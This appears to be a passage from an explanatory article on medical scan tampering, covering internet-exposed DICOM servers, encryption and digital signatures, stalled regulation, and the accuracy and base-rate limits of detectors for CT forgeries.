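Mirsky had to enter a building, but some imaging servers can be reached over the internet. Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 PACS servers with a quick search on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Huq and Alves, working for the security company Trend Micro, repeated the search in November and December 2025. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, they report finding 3,627 DICOM servers in more than 100 countries, a third of them in the United States.

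That is nearly twice the earlier number of DICOM servers, but the two counts used different methods, so exposure may not have doubled. The 2019 figure came from a simple search, whereas Huq and Alves checked several of the network ports that DICOM uses and tried to exclude decoys that researchers set up to attract hackers. They also cite a 2023 count of more than 3,800 servers, which suggests that the number has been roughly level in recent years. Thousands of servers are still exposed despite the warnings of 2019.

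These servers were poorly secured. Only five of the 3,627 used the port reserved for encrypted DICOM traffic, although others may encrypt on a different port. Almost all (99.56 per cent) accepted a connection addressed to a generic default name, which suggests they were not checking the identity of connecting systems. And 321 ran a 2009 version of the viewing program OsiriX. Huq and Alves did not examine the servers directly, so their figures do not show how many would have let an intruder replace a patient's images. Not all of the servers were in hospitals. Of the 334 organisations they could identify, 63 were educational and 40 governmental.

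Counts in other surveys depend heavily on the method used. Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online* (2026) reports more than 30 British systems that answered DICOM requests from the public internet, while Huq and Alves counted 75 in the United Kingdom. Modat's *Exposed to the Bare Bone* (2025) reports 1.2 million, but that figure covers healthcare devices and systems of every kind worldwide, so it isn't comparable to the counts of imaging servers. All three surveys come from companies that sell security products and benefit if the problem looks large. Still, the servers are real, and any one of them could let an intruder in without a visit to the hospital.

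### Has anyone altered a patient's scan?

The Post's 2019 story, Mirsky's interviews that year, and the later surveys by Huq and Alves and by Rapid7 report no confirmed case of someone maliciously altering a patient's scan. The incidents Huq and Alves list are privacy failures. In 2019, researchers found hundreds of millions of medical images open to the public, and in April 2025 the US government took enforcement action over a radiology archive breach that exposed nearly 300,000 patients' records. Rapid7 says research has shown, "under controlled conditions", that medical images can be altered.

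In 2019, Mirsky said in JD Supra's *Addressing deep fake scans is critical* that there was a chance some malicious actors had already tried to tamper with medical scans. He predicted that tampering would become a more evident problem within two to four years, or by 2023 at the latest. He thought insurance fraud was the most likely use to spread, because patients can get copies of their own scans without breaking into anything.

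The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with a patient's scan this way. A cancer removed by an attacker looks just like one the radiologist overlooked, which happens often enough without tampering, and a hospital that keeps no independent record of the original image has nothing to compare with the altered one. Criminals may also have had little reason to try, because once inside a hospital's network they can already make money by locking its files and demanding a ransom, which requires neither a neural network nor a particular patient to target.

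## Can altered scans be prevented or detected?

Hospitals could use digital signatures to expose most tampering. The DICOM standard already includes them, but few manufacturers have built them into their products. Software that looks for traces of forgery in the image itself has improved a good deal since 2024, but it still raises too many false alarms to screen every scan in a hospital.

### What encryption protects

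Encryption would have defeated the device that Mirsky connected in the hospital. DICOM can send images over TLS, the protocol that also secures web pages. The scanner and the PACS server agree on secret keys, which the scanner uses to encrypt everything it sends. A device on the cable between them can intercept only scrambled data, and if it changes any of that data, the server detects the change and rejects the message. The two machines also have to prove their identity with certificates. Otherwise an intruder's device could pose as the server, receive the scan, alter it and pass it on.

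Encryption in transit protects a scan only until it arrives. The server decrypts the scan on receipt, and the workstation needs a readable file to display. Malware on either machine can alter that file, and someone with a doctor's stolen password can log in. Encrypting the server's disk protects the files if someone steals the disk, but the server still decrypts them for any authorized user or program.

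DICOM has supported TLS since 1999 but does not require it, according to DICOM's *Security* page. Manufacturers choose whether to build it in, and hospitals choose whether to turn it on. Hospitals quite commonly connect their sites through an encrypted tunnel and send unencrypted DICOM through it, which *Security* describes as possibly inadvisable. The tunnel protects scans between sites but not on the network inside each one, which is where Mirsky put the device.

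### How a signature exposes a changed file

A digital signature stays with the file, so it can reveal a change wherever the change happened. The scanner holds a private key that never leaves it, and the hospital's workstations hold the matching public key. When the scanner finishes a scan $m$, it runs the file through a hash function $H$, which reduces it to a short fingerprint $H(m)$. Changing even one voxel produces a completely different fingerprint. The scanner then uses its private key to compute a signature from the fingerprint and stores the signature in the file.

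When a radiologist opens the file, which may now be an altered version $m'$, the workstation computes $H(m')$ and uses the public key to check it against the signature. If anything has changed, the check fails, however realistic the forgery is. An attacker can compute the fingerprint of the altered file but can't sign it without the private key.

The signature has to cover the patient's identity and the date as well as the voxels. Otherwise an attacker could put another patient's authentic, validly signed scan under the victim's name, without using a neural network. But correcting a misspelt name then also invalidates the signature, so the hospital needs a procedure for signing corrected files.

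A signature shows only that the file has not changed since signing. If malware on the scanner's computer alters the image first, the scanner will sign the forgery. Signing scans when they arrive at the PACS server protects them much less than signing at the scanner, because by then they have crossed the cable that Mirsky tapped. If someone steals the private key, they can sign anything, and the hospital must treat every scan signed with that key since the theft as suspect.

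The simplest way to get around a signature is to delete it. The altered file then looks like one from an older scanner that never signed its images, and a viewer that accepts unsigned files will open it without a warning. Many viewers may never check signatures at all. *DICOM images have been hacked! Now what?*, by Desjardins, Mirsky and colleagues (*American Journal of Roentgenology*, 2020), sets out what it would take to secure DICOM images. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images*, the team wants every receiving system to check signatures routinely and warn the user when one is missing or invalid.

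As an alternative to a signature, the scanner can hide a watermark, a faint pattern in the voxels. Tampering damages the pattern, and the damage can also show where the scan was changed. A watermark can survive when someone copies the image out of its DICOM file and loses the signature. But it slightly alters an image that doctors use for diagnosis, and like a signature, it needs a secret key and a viewer that checks for it.

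### Why hospitals don't use these features

Benoit Desjardins, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania's hospital, wrote the article with Mirsky and several DICOM security experts. Desjardins told Diagnostic Imaging that most of the standard's security features "cannot be used because they have not been implemented by the manufacturers". Hospitals rarely ask for them when they buy equipment, so manufacturers have little incentive to add them. Desjardins therefore urged radiology departments to require the features in their purchase contracts.

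*Imaging Systems Vulnerable to Cyberattack*, a Healthcare Innovation interview about the article, gives two more reasons. Manufacturers had assumed that medical images were already safe in storage and on the network. Signatures and encryption also require a system for issuing, storing and recovering keys, which is complex and takes a lot of work to run. The second reason is likely to last longer, because a hospital may have scanners from several manufacturers and keep them for many years, and doctors still need the scans if a certificate expires.

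Little evidence suggests that practice had changed much by 2026. Huq and Alves surveyed imaging servers open to the internet and found almost none on the port reserved for encrypted traffic. Moving to the cloud has not solved the problem, since 1,119 of the 3,627 servers were on cloud platforms, where healthcare organisations are still responsible for configuring them properly. The survey covered the worst-protected servers, so it is weak evidence about hospitals that keep their systems off the internet, and it did not measure the use of signatures.

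U.S. regulation has moved slowly. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required manufacturers seeking clearance for a new connected device to give the FDA a plan for handling security flaws and a list of the device's software components. This should make new scanners more secure, but it does much less for equipment that hospitals already own.

In January 2025, the health department proposed a broader change to the Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, with new and expanded requirements for encryption and multi-factor authentication. The government had expected to take final action in May 2026, but it has since reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and now projects July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*. The law firm Clark Hill notes in *HHS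 Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) that even this date is a planning estimate. For now, the existing rule lets a hospital go without encryption if it documents why encrypting would not be reasonable.

### Why CT needs its own detectors

Without a signature, the only evidence of tampering may be in the image. Desjardins advised radiologists who suspect a problem to look for the same finding in views along other axes and in the scout image, the flat X-ray picture that technologists use to plan a scan. The other views are a weak check against CT-GAN because it alters a three-dimensional block, so any view that the workstation computes from the altered scan will show the same false nodule. The scout image is a better check because the attacker would have to alter it separately, although even a real nodule might be too small to show up on it.

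Investigators have long had software for finding forgeries in photographs. Tiny manufacturing differences between the elements of a camera's sensor, each of which records one point of the scene, leave the same faint pattern in every photograph. A pasted patch lacks this pattern. A CT scanner measures how much X-ray passes through the body from many angles, and a computer calculates each voxel from all of these projections. Every voxel therefore mixes readings from many detector elements, so the scan has no such pattern. *CTForensics* reports that two forgery detectors developed for ordinary photographs, UFD and SAFE, were right 50 and 54 per cent of the time on CT-GAN's images, where guessing would give 50.

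### Back-in-Time Diffusion

Mirsky's own group built a detector for medical scans, which Grabovski, Yasur and colleagues (2024), in *Back-in-Time Diffusion*, tested on CT-GAN's output. It uses a diffusion model trained on authentic scans, which learns what such scans should look like at each denoising step. The detector takes a suspect image $x$, runs a single denoising step on it to get $\hat{x}$, and uses the squared difference as its score:

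$$s(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

A high score means the image doesn't fit what the model has learned about authentic scans. The method needs no examples of forgeries, so it isn't tied to the characteristics of one forging program. One step generally works best. On one set of removals made with Stable Diffusion, the AUC was 0.98 after one step and 0.69 after ten.

Mirsky's detector had an AUC of 0.81 on CT-GAN's injections but only 0.55 on its removals. Guessing would score 0.5, and the best of the other methods tested reached 0.60 on removals. Grabovski and colleagues think removals are harder to detect because they leave almost nothing anatomically odd, so a detector has to rely on the noise, and CT-GAN covers its traces with noise that Mirsky's team had added to make the scans look real.

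The abstract makes the detector look much better at finding removals, with an average AUC of 0.96. That can't be an equally weighted average of the three sets of removals, because even if the detector had scored a perfect 1.0 on the two sets not made with CT-GAN, the average would be only 0.85. The figure is in the revised abstract of October 2024, and Grabovski and colleagues kept it in the abstract published in an ACM journal in October 2025. Anyone who reads only the abstract would conclude that the detector is better at finding removals than injections, but the opposite is true on CT-GAN's scans.

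### Detectors since 2024

*HexMIL* (Pontorno, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result on CT-GAN's scans. Its detector divides a scan into slices and each slice into small overlapping patches. It learns how much weight to give each patch and each slice, then combines them into one prediction for the whole scan. The training labels mark each scan only as authentic or altered, but the learned weights also map where the alteration probably is.

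The researchers trained the detector on forgeries from one generator and tested it on forgeries from others. A hospital would face the same problem, because it wouldn't know which generator an attacker had used. The detector's average AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On CT-GAN's scans, its AUC was 0.88, 0.94 or 0.91, depending on which generator had supplied the training examples.

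Pontorno and colleagues do not report results for injections and removals separately, but their scores suggest that the detector catches many removals. When both kinds of forgery are compared with the same authentic scans, the combined AUC is the average of the two separate AUCs, weighted by the number of forgeries of each kind. If half of the CT-GAN forgeries were removals, the detector would have needed at least 0.77 on removals to reach 0.88 overall, even with a perfect score on injections. That would be a clear improvement on 0.55. The map is also useful, since its strongest point fell inside the altered region about 70 per cent of the time. But all the scans came from one collection, and the researchers say the detector still needs testing on scans from other hospitals and machines.

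Such tests can be misleading when the real and altered scans come from different collections. The detector presented in *CTForensics* was trained on images from one generator. It was right 96 per cent of the time on average across ten generators, and 90 per cent of the time on CT-GAN. FreqNet, an older program that looks for unusual frequencies in an image, did better on CT-GAN, at 98 per cent. Yet when Pontorno and colleagues tested FreqNet on CT-GAN's scans, its AUC was only 0.56 to 0.67. Different training data may explain part of the gap. Another likely reason is that the real images in *CTForensics* came from a different collection than the scans CT-GAN had altered, so a program could score well by telling the two collections apart. In *HexMIL*, the real and altered scans came from the same collection.

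Detectors can do better than specialists, at least on images that are synthetic throughout. Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, compared their detector with a radiologist on ultrasound, MRI, CT and X-ray images. The detector was right 90 per cent of the time and the radiologist 72 per cent, which is close to the 75 per cent average that Neuroscience News reported for forewarned radiologists in Tordjman's X-ray study. A pathologist and a gastroenterologist also did worse than the detector on images from their own fields. However, the detector had trained on images from the same twelve generators that produced the test images, and there was only one specialist in each field. The test did not include local changes like CT-GAN's.

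Making local changes has also become much easier. CT-GAN's builders had to collect nodules and train a network for each kind of tampering. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MedForge*, made 60,000 forgeries using ten image editors that follow written instructions, including the commercial GPT-Image and Nano-Banana. The editors added or erased signs of disease in chest X-rays, brain MRI images and photographs of the retina. These are all flat images, whereas in a CT scan an editor would have to keep a nodule consistent from slice to slice.

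The detector that Chen and colleagues trained on these forgeries was right 99 per cent of the time, and 94 per cent when they left four of the editors out of its training. Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, was right 69 per cent of the time, even with written hints. The detector also explains its results. When the researchers stopped requiring it to mark the suspicious area first, it was just as accurate, but its score for the quality of its explanations fell from 90 to 54 out of 100 because it often gave made-up reasons for correct answers. A doctor who relied on the explanation to decide whether to believe an alarm could easily be misled.

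None of these tests involved an attacker trying to beat the detector. Anyone with a copy of a published detector can try this by using it as an extra discriminator when training a GAN. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that forgers could use their detector to make better fakes.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy in a real hospital would face the problem that altered scans are rare. Suppose, as a purely hypothetical example, that attackers alter 10 scans in every million and that a detector is right 95 per cent of the time on both altered and authentic scans. It catches 9 or 10 of the altered scans. It also flags 5 per cent of the 999,990 authentic ones, which is about 50,000. The chance that a flagged scan really is altered is then:

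$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 999{,}990} \approx 0.0002$$

That is about one in 5,300. Radiologists took ten minutes a scan in CT-GAN's blind trial, and at that rate rereading the flagged scans would take more than 8,000 hours. It would also achieve little, since radiologists who know about the tampering still miss most removals. The hospital would need to scan the patients again or find an untouched copy of each file.

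For at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one authentic scan in 100,000. Current tests are too small to show whether any detector is that good. *CTForensics* has 14,995 authentic test images, and a detector that wrongly flagged none of them could still have a false-alarm rate of one in 5,000.

Signatures don't have this problem, because an unchanged file passes the check no matter how many scans the hospital makes. False alarms will still occur, for example when a certificate has expired, but the hospital can trace and fix the cause. So it makes more sense to rely on signatures for routine protection and keep detectors for scans without them, such as those in old archives or on discs that patients bring.

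Detectors are also more useful when there is already reason to suspect a scan. If an insurer's investigators ran 1,000 suspicious scans through the same hypothetical detector, and 100 were forged, it would catch 95 of them and wrongly flag 45 authentic scans, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct.
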